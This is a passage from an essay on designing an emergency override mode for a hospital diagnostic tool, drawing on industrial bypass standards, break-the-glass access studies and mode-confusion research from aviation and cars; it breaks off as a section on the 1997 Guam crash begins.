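The military battle short setting can override some protections and leave others in place. *TM 9-6115-668-13*, a technical manual for a generator that powers a radar, lists how the generator responds to nine faults while the setting is on. The generator keeps running through faults in battery charging, oil pressure, oil or cylinder-head temperature, voltage and generator temperature. An air-filter fault produces only an indication. The generator still stops supplying power if the frequency is wrong, the load is too great or power flows back into it. All fault indications keep working, so the crew can see that the oil pressure is low while the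 generator keeps running.

The split seems to depend on what each fault could harm. Low oil pressure and overheating mainly damage the generator, which a crew under attack may be willing to lose. Power at the wrong frequency could disable the radar, making it pointless to keep the generator running. Voltage faults fit this reasoning less well, because the wrong voltage can also harm a radar.

The setting is also limited in time. *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, a manual for a similar generator, warns crews to use the manual switch only for short periods, to avoid damaging the generator. According to the same manual, signals from the control station normally turn battle short on automatically during phases of radar operation when the power supply has to be especially reliable. An automatic start makes sense here because the signals show directly when power matters most, but few hospital signals are as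 clear.

Battle short separates detecting a fault from acting on it, and a decision-support tool can do the same. Its allergy check can keep looking for dangerous combinations and showing warnings, while the emergency mode lets the clinician proceed despite them. That might be reasonable if the patient will die without the drug and the recorded allergy is a mild rash.

Whether the mode suspends a check altogether should depend on how long the check takes. Let e be the share of orders in which the check catches a serious error, H the harm of such an error and L the harm of the delay. Suspending the check is worthwhile when L > eH. If a pharmacist's review takes four minutes and catches a serious error in 1 order out of 100, suspending it makes sense only when a four-minute delay does more than a hundredth of the harm of a serious error. A delay probably does that much harm when the order is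 for adrenaline in a cardiac arrest, but almost certainly not when it is for an antibiotic for an ear infection. An automatic allergy check takes a fraction of a second, so turning it off saves almost no time.

Some checks should still be able to block answers in emergency mode, much like the frequency cut-out. One is the check that the tool has opened the right patient's record. If it hasn't, every answer on the screen concerns the wrong person, and getting answers faster doesn't help. Another is the check for faulty input, such as a blood pressure of zero from a disconnected cuff.

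When an emergency switch removes every check, a user who needs to get past one obstacle loses all the other protections too, usually without having thought about them. Magnussen and Stavik, in a master's thesis on access to Norwegian hospital records, found that emergency access could override almost all the security measures in the systems they studied. A switch that removes every check is easier to build, and the designer doesn't have to predict which check will get in the way. But a designer who can't say which check the mode needs to suspend probably hasn't found out why the normal mode is too slow.

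### What industry requires of a bypass

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that shut a process down when, for instance, the pressure rises too high. Staff sometimes have to bypass part of such a system to test or repair it. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, sets out conditions for doing so. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky*, quotes many of its clauses in a white paper for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software, and the engineering website Instrumentation Tools quotes others. The main requirements are:

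- The design must minimise the need to bypass the system while hazards are present.
- A plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures, meaning other ways of controlling the risk, are in place and adequate.
- Every bypass needs authorisation, and key locks or passwords must prevent unauthorised use.
- Every bypass needs an indication, and a log must record the status of all of them.
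- Operators must know the maximum time allowed in bypass and what to do before removing it.

Under the standard, designers should also install bypasses so that alarms and manual shutdown keep working. As in battle short, the operator still sees the measurement and the alarm, and only the automatic action is off.

The standard requires procedures to set a maximum time for a bypass, but only suggests that designers consider enforcing a time limit in the equipment or limiting how many bypasses can be active at once. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from a chemical-industry safety centre, says that staff should not share bypass passwords. It recommends enough redundancy that staff can repair one device without disabling the whole safeguard.

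Most industrial bypasses are planned, so an engineer has time to fill in a form. An emergency leaves no time for that, so the same protection has to come from work done earlier. The hospital can carry out the hazard analysis before installing the mode and authorise roles instead of individual uses. A clinician can identify herself by tapping a badge, which takes a second or two, while a forgotten password could take minutes. An unusual number of simultaneous bypasses should alert a supervisor without blocking anyone, because a fixed limit could deny the mode to the fifth patient from a bus crash.

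Compensating measures carry over well. While the pharmacist's review is off, a second person at the bedside can read the drug's name and the patient's name aloud. This check is weaker than a review, but it takes a few seconds and could catch a wrong vial.

Software designers probably skip the first requirement in the list more often than the others. A cabinet search that recognised brand names would have removed the need for the override that preceded the vecuronium death.

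### Making the mode end by itself

People in an emergency think about the patient and then move on to the next one, so a mode that stays on until somebody remembers to switch it off will sometimes stay on for hours.

SEW-Eurodrive's *EDM muting*, part of the documentation for a motor drive, describes a timed function that suppresses the drive's responses to certain faults. Muting ends after a set period of 1 to 60 minutes if a technician starts it from the keypad, or after 5 minutes if it starts through the emergency mode. It also ends if another fault appears, if someone acknowledges a fault, or if the keypad that started it loses its connection. After it ends by itself, every source that requested it must withdraw the request before anyone can start it again, so a jammed button can't keep it on forever. The drive then blocks a normal restart.

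Only the expiry is worth copying. The function suppresses the fault responses of all the drive's safety functions, so it is more like the switch that removes every check than like battle short. Blocking a restart makes sense for a motor, which is usually safe when stationary, but a diagnostic tool should return to normal service.

With a shorter time limit, the mode stays on for less time after the need has passed but is more likely to expire during a long emergency. Suppose that out of 100 emergencies, 80 end within 10 minutes, another 15 within 20 minutes and the last 5 within an hour. Suppose also that nobody turns the mode off by hand and that clinicians renew it whenever it expires too early.

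| Limit | Total time with the mode on | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,400 minutes | 40 |
| 20 minutes | 2,200 minutes | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 6,000 minutes | 0 |

Shortening the limit from 60 minutes to 20 removes 3,800 minutes of mostly needless exposure and adds 10 renewals. Shortening it again to 10 minutes removes only 800 more and adds another 30 renewals, many of them in the longest and probably worst emergencies. A hospital can repeat the calculation with its own records.

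Users also have to know how the limit works. For *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to patient records in Norway, Hystad (2014) surveyed hospital staff whose exceptional access to a record lasted one day by default. The staff listed this limit among their main problems, although they could set a longer period themselves.

Ending the mode can also do harm. If it expires while the clinician is reading "Possible pulmonary embolism", the answer shouldn't vanish from the screen. Elliott describes bypass software that prevents the removal of a bypass when removing it would immediately shut the plant down. A decision-support tool could keep existing answers on the screen, marked as emergency answers, and apply the normal threshold to new ones. It should also run the checks that the mode had suspended on any unfinished orders. Otherwise a drug ordered in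 minute 19 could reach the patient in minute 40 without review.

The scope of the mode matters as much as its duration. If it applies to one patient's record, the system works normally when the clinician opens the next record, even if she has forgotten that the mode is on. If it applies to the whole terminal or ward, one patient's collapse reduces protection for everyone treated there in the next 20 minutes.

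### Who is told and what is logged

The patient's record has to show that the mode is on wherever staff open it, because everyone who might act on the tool's output for this patient needs to know. Someone outside the room should know as well. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes how an email, text message or phone call can alert a responsible person when a user "breaks the glass", a common term for using emergency access to open records. That person can then look into whether the access was justified. In a collapse, the same message could also go to an on-call pharmacist, who can start checking orders at once and so replace part of the suspended review.

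The log should record who started the mode, for which patient, when and why, which checks were off, which warnings the clinician proceeded past and how the mode ended. It should also mark each answer that the normal threshold would have hidden. Once the hospital knows the final diagnoses, it can use those entries to calculate how often answers between 0.5 and 0.9 are right in real emergencies. It needs those figures to set the threshold.

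Logging can discourage people from using the mode. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 5.1% had at least once avoided opening information they should have read because the system would log it. In another survey, of 264 hospital staff, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading information they should have read. Both surveys concerned privacy, where staff fear being accused of snooping, so the effect may be smaller for a diagnostic tool. Hospitals should still tell staff plainly that they won't be penalized for turning the mode on unnecessarily if they acted in good faith.

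### How emergency access becomes routine

Good rules for switching an emergency mode on can weaken with use. Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, studied a children's emergency department, where one would expect overrides to be justified more often than elsewhere. Staff made 445 overrides in ten weeks, and the study analysed the 99 that remained after exclusions. On average, nurses took the drug out about 4 minutes after the prescription entered the record. Pharmacists also approved prescriptions after about 4 minutes, and patients received their drugs after 8. Waiting for the pharmacist would typically have added almost no delay.

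Paterson and colleagues concluded that most of the situations didn't require immediate treatment, though averages may hide a few cases in which the override saved important minutes. A nurse at the cabinet can't know that approval is seconds away, so a cabinet that displayed "pharmacist reviewing now" might prevent many of these overrides without forbidding any.

The 583 override-related error reports that Grissinger collected in Pennsylvania are also weak evidence of routine use. Medicine cabinets accounted for 70% of them. Fewer than a quarter came from intensive care units and emergency departments, and the largest number came from general medical and surgical wards. The evidence is weak because those wards also have more patients.

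Norwegian studies of access to patient records give better figures because the systems log every use. Hospitals there have two kinds of exception to the normal access rules. One is for genuine emergencies and is called "blue light" in the country's most widely used hospital record system. The other, "green light", is for legitimate work those rules don't cover, such as answering a question from another hospital.

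Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system and found that exceptions were too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, report that these exceptions made up about 25% of all accesses and were concentrated in certain wards. Hystad reports a share of 17% in Rostad's study of eight hospitals, nearly all of it ordinary exceptions.

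Hystad's own data come from a hospital trust in southern Norway. In August and September 2013, its staff used exceptions 33,577 times, and only 180 of these were blue light. The most common stated reason was internal control or quality assurance (10,031 times), followed by enquiries from the patient's clinician (6,733) and follow-up work (4,844).

That is about 550 exceptions a day, three of them blue light. Norwegian rules require hospitals to follow up each emergency access as a deviation from normal practice. This seems manageable for three a day, but nobody can investigate 550. Magnussen and Stavik simulated the task for a large hospital and found that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

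Software can narrow the search. Hystad describes a trial in Oslo in which a program analysed 7.3 million record accesses and gave 150 of them an especially high score for unusual behaviour. Managers followed up 29. Hystad thought this number suspiciously low, since between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff in the two surveys admitted reading records without a professional reason.

The blue-light count may also have been low partly because green light existed. It gave staff who were blocked in ordinary work another way through, so they had little reason to claim an emergency. A decision-support tool could offer a similar "search more widely" button for non-urgent cases, with all checks left on. Emergency mode would then stay rare enough for someone to review every use.

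### Lax use or an obstructive normal mode

Frequent exceptions can mean that people have become careless, or that the normal mode stops them from doing their jobs. There is evidence for both in Norway. In one hospital project that Hystad cites, a third of the most frequent users of exceptions didn't consciously choose among the reasons on the menu. In the project's interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called the procedure irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

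The pattern of use, however, suggests that the normal rules were a large part of the problem. Rostad and Edsberg found that exceptions clustered in certain wards, which carelessness alone wouldn't obviously explain. At Hystad's hospital, secretaries used an exception about 20 times each in two months and senior doctors about 8 times. By these averages, secretaries accounted for roughly a third of the total. Their work involves opening the records of patients who have already gone home, which access rules built around current treatment don't provide for. In the survey of 395 staff, 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them from doing a task.

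Careless use of the emergency mode calls for a clearer entry rule, feedback to heavy users and perhaps one more step before the mode starts. If people use it because the normal mode obstructs their work, the normal mode needs repair. Adding a 30-second step in that case takes more than four and a half hours of staff time a day at 550 exceptions, and may not prevent any of them. The opposite mistake is to make exceptional access normal because people use it so much, which removes a protection when the heavy use may only be a habit.

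The log can help tell the two apart. Rostad and Edsberg could not use many of the stated reasons because they were standard phrases or uninformative, but the informative ones showed which needs the normal rules should cover. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the process of care. Rostad also proposed six new reasons for the exception menu, including referrals and requests from relatives. Hystad's hospital already had equivalents for four of them and still recorded more than 16,000 exceptions a month. Better menu choices improve the log, but the user still has to use the exception.

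Repairing the normal mode is hard. Hystad's hospital had moved in 2012 to decision-based access. The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* explains that this kind of access depends on a staff member's involvement with the patient instead of their role in the organisation. Magnussen and Stavik had expected such a change to reduce the problem. Hystad gives no count from before the change, so it may have helped, but it clearly left many needs uncovered.

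For the diagnostic tool, the effect of drift follows from the earlier calculation. If the penalty for silence in an emergency is 5 points, the mode saves 0.75 points each time it is started in a real emergency and loses 0.65 each time it is started needlessly. If 80 of every 100 starts are for real emergencies, the mode saves 47 points in total. If habit lowers that number to 30, it loses 23 points, even though the software and its accuracy are the same.

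### A specification for the thousand collapses

The settings below assume that silence costs half as much as a wrong answer in an emergency and a tenth as much otherwise.

| Decision | Setting |
|---|---|
| Who starts it | Any clinician treating the patient, with a badge and one press. The tool suggests the mode when someone calls the resuscitation team. |
| Scope | One patient's record. Every other record opens in normal mode. |
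| Threshold | 0.5 instead of 0.9. Weaker answers stay hidden, since 70% of them are wrong. |
| Search | Adds old discharge letters and shows up to three candidates. |
| Checks that still block | Patient identity and faulty input data. |
| Checks that only warn | Allergies and drug interactions. |
| Check that waits | The specialist's review of the diagnosis, which normally comes before the answer appears. |
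| Actions | Below 0.9, the panel suggests only tests and steps that are easy to undo. |
| Who hears | Everyone who opens the record, plus the on-call specialist and pharmacist. |
| End | One press, or 20 minutes after the start. The tool gives two minutes' warning, and one press renews the mode. |
| After the end | Emergency answers stay visible with a label. Unfinished orders go through the full checks, and the specialist reviews the diagnosis. |

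Compared with normal service, these settings add 350 answers per 1,000 cases, 250 of them right and 100 wrong. A reviewer should check each use of the mode within a few days and record whether the emergency was real. Once the share of real emergencies falls towards 46%, the lower threshold is close to doing more harm than good, and the hospital should find out why people are turning the mode on. If they mainly want to reach the old discharge letters, the hospital should add those letters to the normal search.

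## Why people lose track of which mode a system is in

The specification above works only if everyone who reads the panel knows which mode the tool is in. Researchers call it mode confusion when someone believes a system is in one mode but it is in another. If that person then does something that would be right in the assumed mode but is wrong in the actual one, they make a mode error. The evidence on both comes mainly from cockpits and cars, and none of the studies below tested an emergency mode in a decision-support system.

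### From text editors to autopilots

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 slips, or unintended actions. Some were mode errors, in which a person misjudged the situation and did what would have been right in a different one. In one experimental text editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole document, and then the ability to undo the damage. Norman later drew design rules from such slips in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, mode errors suggest that a system needs better feedback about its state.

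A text editor with modes switches between them only when the user tells it to. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the concept of mode error should be broadened to cover automation that changes mode without a direct command. An autopilot may switch modes because the aircraft has reached its target altitude, or because staying in the present mode would be unsafe. Pilots then have to keep track of changes they didn't make. A mode error in an editor does no damage until somebody types, but a pilot who has lost track of the autopilot's mode can make a serious error by doing nothing.

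### What pilots didn't know and what they didn't notice

Sarter and Woods sent 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots a survey about the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly a programmed route almost from takeoff to landing. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand.

Pilots with earlier experience of computerised cockpits were less likely to report surprises or gaps in their understanding. Among the 104 pilots without that experience, 72% reported surprises and 54% reported gaps. Among the 19 pilots with it, 42% reported surprises and 11% reported gaps. Experience seems to have closed gaps in knowledge more than it prevented surprises, although 19 is a small group and the pilots were judging their own knowledge.

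The pilots also reported particular incidents, 28 of which involved mode changes that nobody had commanded. In the most common type, a pilot had set the autopilot to climb or descend at a fixed rate. When this made the aircraft fly too fast or too slowly, the autopilot switched to a mode that prioritized airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically.

Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator to find out what caused such surprises. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Most of the pilots handled routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty. The researchers had also planned events to expose weaknesses, so the results show what can go wrong rather than how often it does on ordinary flights.

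Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards full takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the throttle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Thirteen of them didn't understand how the throttle behaved during takeoff. The other three could explain it but hadn't used the knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

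Later, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the guidance symbols disappeared from the pilots' main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display. This delay is worrying for any system that signals a lost protection by leaving something out, such as an allergy warning. About half the pilots also didn't know what the aircraft would do after losing the signal, so noticing the loss sooner would have solved only part of the problem.

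A third kind of lapse depended heavily on experience. Pilots sometimes entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to activate a mode that would bring the aircraft to it. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in all, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did, once each.

These lapses need different remedies. Teaching pilots how the throttle works would have helped the 13 who didn't know, but the three who already knew needed practice using that knowledge in a realistic emergency. Neither kind of training would make a symbol's disappearance easier to notice. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this", and pilots may not ask for training because they can avoid the modes they understand poorly.

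In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. They also found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Finding out this way can leave too little time to recover.

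### A cruise control drawn as states

Feedback can be so poor that even a perfectly trained user cannot tell which mode a system is in. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, show how to find such faults by drawing a diagram of the system's states, with arrows for the events that move it between them.

Their example is an incident that happened to Degani. One rainy night, he was driving in slow traffic and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. The rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was on. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve at a busy junction. He took his foot off the accelerator to slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car surged forward. He lost control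 and shot into the junction, which was luckily empty.

Andre and Degani describe the system as five levels.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored but not in use | Controls the speed |
| 4 | Engaged, but overridden | Keeps the car above the set speed with the accelerator |
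| 5 | Engaged and holding the set speed | Does nothing |

Pressing the "set speed" button takes the car from level 2 to level 5. Pressing the accelerator takes it from level 5 to level 4, and braking takes it to level 3. The "resume" button returns it from level 3 to level 5. The driver causes all of these changes, but the car returns from level 4 to level 5 automatically when it slows to the set speed.

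If the driver lifts his foot from the accelerator at level 2, the car keeps slowing down. At level 4, it slows to 40 and then the engine takes over. The switches are in the same position at both levels, so a driver who doesn't remember what he did ten miles ago can't predict which will happen, even, as Andre and Degani point out, if he understands the system completely. They deliberately assume that he doesn't remember, because they think a display should make memory unnecessary.

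A designer can apply the same test to any system by checking for two states that look alike but respond differently to the same event. If a clinician orders a drug the patient is allergic to, the ward's system blocks the order in normal mode but lets it through with a warning in emergency mode. If the order screen looks the same in both modes, the clinician, like the driver, cannot tell which result to expect when she presses the button.

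### A definition and four causes

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, noticed that researchers had studied mode confusion for years without defining it precisely. Their definition compares what a user perceives a system doing with what her mental picture of the system allows. Mode confusion occurs if the system can do something that her picture rules out, or fail to do something that her picture requires, and the difference matters for safety. For example, a caller who dials a number and expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone is not confused by either, but would be if the phone itself began to ring.

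The user's picture can therefore be vaguer than the real system, as long as it isn't wrong. A clinician needs to know whether a specialist has reviewed the diagnosis on the screen, but not how the tool searches old discharge letters. Other researchers who used software to look for mode confusion had required the user's picture to match the system exactly, which would mean users had to know far more than they need to for safety.

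Bredereke and Lankenau also show why confusion can be hard to trace. In a small example, the user's mental model lacks one of the system's modes. The model stops matching the system at the second input, but the user sees nothing unexpected until the fourth, so someone who looks for the cause at the moment of surprise will miss it.

They sort mode confusions by cause and derive a design remedy for each. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the emergency mode.

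| Cause | Example in an emergency mode | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge of the system | The clinician doesn't know that the mode postpones the specialist's review. | Write down exactly what the system does in every mode, and base the training on it. |
| Wrong simplification | She learned about the postponed review, but remembers only that the mode "shows more answers". | Describe the safety-relevant behaviour separately, or mark it clearly. |
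| Wrong observation | An order form covers the mode label, or she sees the label without taking it in. | Check that users can see every safety-relevant change and that they reliably notice it. |
| Wrong processing | She saw the mode start, but has lost track of whether it has ended. | Make the system as predictable as possible, and show the user any choice the software makes. |

They tested the approach on a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles. They wrote formal descriptions of the wheelchair and of one user's understanding of it, and a program searched for sequences of events in which the two disagreed. This exposed three confusions. In one, the wheelchair braked for an obstacle behind the user's shoulder, which made no sense to a user who saw only a clear path ahead. Their remedy was a light that comes on when the wheelchair is avoiding something. In another, the user wrongly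 believed that the wheels always straightened when the chair stopped. The user was Lankenau himself, who knew the wheelchair well and had read its code. The test covered only his understanding, so other users may have other misunderstandings.

The definition depends on surprise, which suits vehicles better than software that gives advice. A wheelchair user notices the misunderstanding when the chair brakes for no visible reason, but a clinician who wrongly assumes that a specialist has reviewed a diagnosis may never see anything that contradicts her. For a decision-support tool, it is therefore safer to count any mismatch between the believed and actual modes as mode confusion, whether or not it surprises anyone. The remedy for wrong observation becomes the most important of the four, because the tool's behaviour won't expose the error.

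### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon with 6 crew and 90 passengers. According to BEA, the French air-accident investigation bureau, it was dark and the pilots were flying on instruments. Both were new to the A320. BAAA, an archive of air accidents, reports that the captain had 162 hours on it and the copilot 61.

Pilots of the A320 could set the autopilot's descent in two modes, either as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as a flight path angle in degrees. Both values appeared in the same display. Sarter and Woods, describing such a cockpit, note that the two look almost the same, although "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" sound quite different. To know which one the number meant, a pilot had to check a separate mode indicator.

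RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* reports that the aircraft began to descend at 3,300 feet per minute from 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon guiding its approach. Two miles further on, it should have been at 4,300 feet and descending at about 800 feet per minute. Instead it hit the mountainside near Mont Sainte-Odile at 2,620 feet. At 3,300 feet per minute, the descent lasted about 43 seconds. The crash killed 87 people, and nine survived.

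The best-known explanation of the 1992 accident near Mont Sainte-Odile is that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered it while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. Bredereke and Lankenau, among others, treat this as established. The Commission of Investigation was more careful in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), which the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, provides in English.

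The commission established that the aircraft descended about four times as fast as it should have, with its nose abnormally low and its speed increasing, and that the crew didn't notice. It regarded the crew's failure to notice as a condition of the accident under every explanation it considered. It could only hypothesize about why the autopilot was descending so fast. According to the FAA text, the commission found no evidence of a fault in the control unit, but some months after the accident it learned of anomalies in such units on other A320s. It therefore couldn't rule out that the mode button had failed or that the unit had corrupted the value the pilot entered, though it considered a malfunction very improbable.

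The numbers partly support the popular explanation. An aircraft that drops from 5,000 feet to 4,300 over two nautical miles descends at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The correct angle thus had the same figure as the vertical speed the aircraft flew, which would be a strange coincidence if the unit had corrupted the value at random. But the match doesn't show whether the pilot forgot to change the mode or pressed the button and it failed. The crew would have been wrong about the mode in either case, though the mistake would have been entirely theirs only in the first.

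Besides a possible mode confusion, the inquiry found that the aircraft lacked a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. The accident is relevant here only for what it suggests about similar-looking values and missing alarms, because the mode involved was not an emergency mode.

The authorities acted before they knew which hypothesis was true. On 20 February 1992, a month after the crash, the commission approved a warning from the French aviation authority to airlines about the risk of confusing the two modes, according to the FAA text. The commission's final report came 21 months later and made recommendations that went beyond the causes it could demonstrate. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the commission also thought the design of the autopilot's controls for climbing and descending could have contributed to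 the accident. Similarly, if two modes in a hospital's system can show the same number with different meanings, the hospital should change the display without waiting for proof that the similarity has harmed someone.

### Partly automated cars and the problem of inference

Drivers, who have far less training than pilots, now face the same problem. Plum and Shi (2025) explain in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that a single car may offer both an assisted mode, in which the driver must watch the road constantly, and an automated mode, in which the car takes over the whole driving task for a while. Some assisted modes let drivers take their hands off the wheel, though they must still watch the road, so drivers can no longer identify the mode by whether they must hold the wheel.

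Most research on whether drivers keep track of these modes has used simulators. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers, 42 of them on driving. It found only a few studies on real roads or test tracks, and one long-term study of everyday driving, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. A simulator session is a weak test of the kind of forgetting Degani experienced after driving for ten miles with the cruise control overridden.

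Plum and Shi raise the more basic objection that nobody can observe mode confusion directly. Researchers infer it from behaviour, which may have other causes. Suppose a driver in assisted mode picks up her phone and answers a message. She may believe that the car is in automated mode, or she may know that she should be watching the road and have decided that the message matters more. Better mode displays would help only in the first case.

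Inferring mode confusion from phone use can be misleading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drivers in assisted mode are confused about the mode, and 80 of those 100 use their phones. Of the 900 who know the mode, 180 also use their phones. A researcher who treats phone use as mode confusion would count 260 drivers as confused, when only 80 of them are. The researcher would also miss the 20 confused drivers who did not use their phones.

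Researchers usually combine several measures of mode confusion, such as driving behaviour, eye movements and questions to the driver. If a driver uses her phone, doesn't look at the mode display and then names the wrong mode, confusion is a much more likely explanation than it would be from the phone use alone. Plum and Shi also recommend separating whether a driver understands the modes from whether she knows which one is active, since she can understand every mode in the car and still be wrong about the active one. They say they know of no established standard method for measuring mode awareness in cars, which makes it hard to compare studies.

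Sarter and Woods had already faced this problem in their simulator. They designed the flight so that pilots who had lost track of the mode would act differently from those who hadn't, and afterwards asked the pilots why they had acted as they did. This let them separate the 13 pilots who didn't understand the automatic throttle from the three who did. They were wary of pausing the flight to ask, because a question about the mode reminds the pilot to think about it. Accident investigators often have less evidence. At Strasbourg, the descent alone was equally consistent with a confused crew and a failed button.

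A hospital's logs can't always show whether a clinician lost track of the mode. If she acts on a 62% lead without further tests, she may have missed the mode label, or she may have read it and judged that there was no time for tests. Someone has to ask her which it was, preferably on the same day.

### Four combinations of actual and believed mode

An emergency mode has nearly all the traits that caused trouble in these studies. It is rarely used, so most clinicians will have about as much practice with it as the trainee pilots had with theirs, or less. In the pilots' survey, 14 reports concerned rarely used features that pilots didn't understand. The pilots added that these features weren't critical, but an emergency mode is critical whenever someone needs it.

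An emergency mode also starts when people have the least attention to spare. Woods and Sarter point out that people have to monitor and communicate more as a situation gets worse, so any extra work a computer creates tends to come at the worst time. Keeping track of the mode is extra work of this kind.

A mode change can also go unnoticed because nothing abrupt happens. Degani found out about his cruise control because the car surged, but a diagnosis looks the same whether the tool's confidence is high or low. In a mode with no confidence threshold, a guess with 40% confidence could appear in the same panel and type as the answers a clinician is used to, which are right 95% of the time. If she acts on it and the patient gets worse, she is likely to attribute that to the illness.

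We can use the 1,000 collapses to compare the mistakes. The tool shows answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 in normal mode and at least 0.5 in emergency mode.

| Actual mode | Believed mode | What the panel shows in 1,000 cases | Harm this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 500 answers, 25 of them wrong, and 500 blanks | The tool's ordinary errors, and no help in half the cases |
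| Emergency | Emergency | 850 answers, 125 of them wrong, and 150 blanks | More wrong answers, but the clinician knows that she should check them |
| Emergency | Normal | 850 answers, 125 of them wrong, and 150 blanks | She trusts 100 additional wrong answers as if a specialist had reviewed them |
| Normal | Emergency | 500 answers, 25 of them wrong, and 500 blanks | She takes a blank to mean that even the wider search found no likely cause |

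In the third row, the clinician thinks that every answer she sees has a 95% chance of being right. That is true of 500 of them, but the 350 that the emergency mode added are right only 71% of the time. She may also order treatment that she would have postponed if she had known that nobody had reviewed the diagnosis.

The fourth row can also do harm, although it looks safer because all the tool's protections are on. Emergency mode would have shown an answer on 350 of the 500 blank panels, and 250 of those answers would have been right. A clinician who believes the mode is on may conclude from a blank panel that pulmonary embolism is unlikely, when the tool is withholding that diagnosis at 62%. She may also try to order an urgent drug past an allergy warning and lose time when the tool blocks the order. That is a mode error in Norman's sense, because the order would have gone through in the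 mode she thought was on.

A rough comparison suggests that the third row is usually worse than the fourth. Suppose a clinician who knows the emergency mode is on catches half of the 100 additional wrong answers by checking them, and one who doesn't know catches none. The clinician who doesn't know then misses 50 more wrong answers per 1,000 cases. The false belief in the fourth row would do as much damage only if it led a clinician to give up on the right diagnosis in 50 of the 250 cases where the tool withheld it. That seems like a lot, but nobody has measured it, and the deferral experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to worry about how clinicians interpret a tool's silence.

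### The person who inherits the mode

The clinician who presses the button knows that she pressed it, but the next person to open the record may not, which puts them in the third row of the table. Sarter and Woods note that a system is harder to keep track of when several people can change its state without each other's consent. They discuss requiring everyone on the team to agree to each change, but doubt that it makes sense to add so much work to a system meant to reduce it. In a collapse it would be impossible, because many of the people who will read the record haven't arrived yet.

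Leaving emergency mode on too long can expose more people than expected to a higher risk of error that they never chose to accept. Suppose the mode stays on ten minutes too long in each of 100 emergencies, and two more people consult the tool's diagnosis during those ten minutes. If their cases resemble the 1,000 collapses, 70 of those 200 consultations will show an answer that normal mode would have withheld, and 20 of those 70 answers will be wrong.

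The specification limits the mode to one patient's record, and a nurse who opens the record of someone who has just collapsed has some reason to expect unusual settings. The 20-minute limit also protects people who open the record later, but it adds a risk for the clinician who started the mode, because the tool changes modes without a direct command when the limit expires. Changes of this kind surprised the pilots in the survey. By the earlier figures, 5 emergencies in 100 last longer than 20 minutes, and in those a team that misses the two-minute warning moves from the second row of the table to the fourth. A blank panel in minute 19 means that no cause has reached a confidence of 0.5, but in minute 21 it may mean only that none has reached 0.9. The two screens would look the same unless the blank panel named the mode.

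## Showing that a protection is off

A mode label on the blank panel would show the team which threshold applies, but the team also needs to know which protections the mode has removed. Two air accidents, neither involving an emergency mode, show what can happen when a warning function is unavailable and the people who would normally benefit from it don't get any signal that it is. At Guam in 1997, staff had suppressed a warning because it raised too many false alarms. At Überlingen in 2002, a radar system was in fallback mode during planned technical work.

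### Guam, 1997

Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul was approaching Guam's airport in rain when it flew into high ground about three miles away. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

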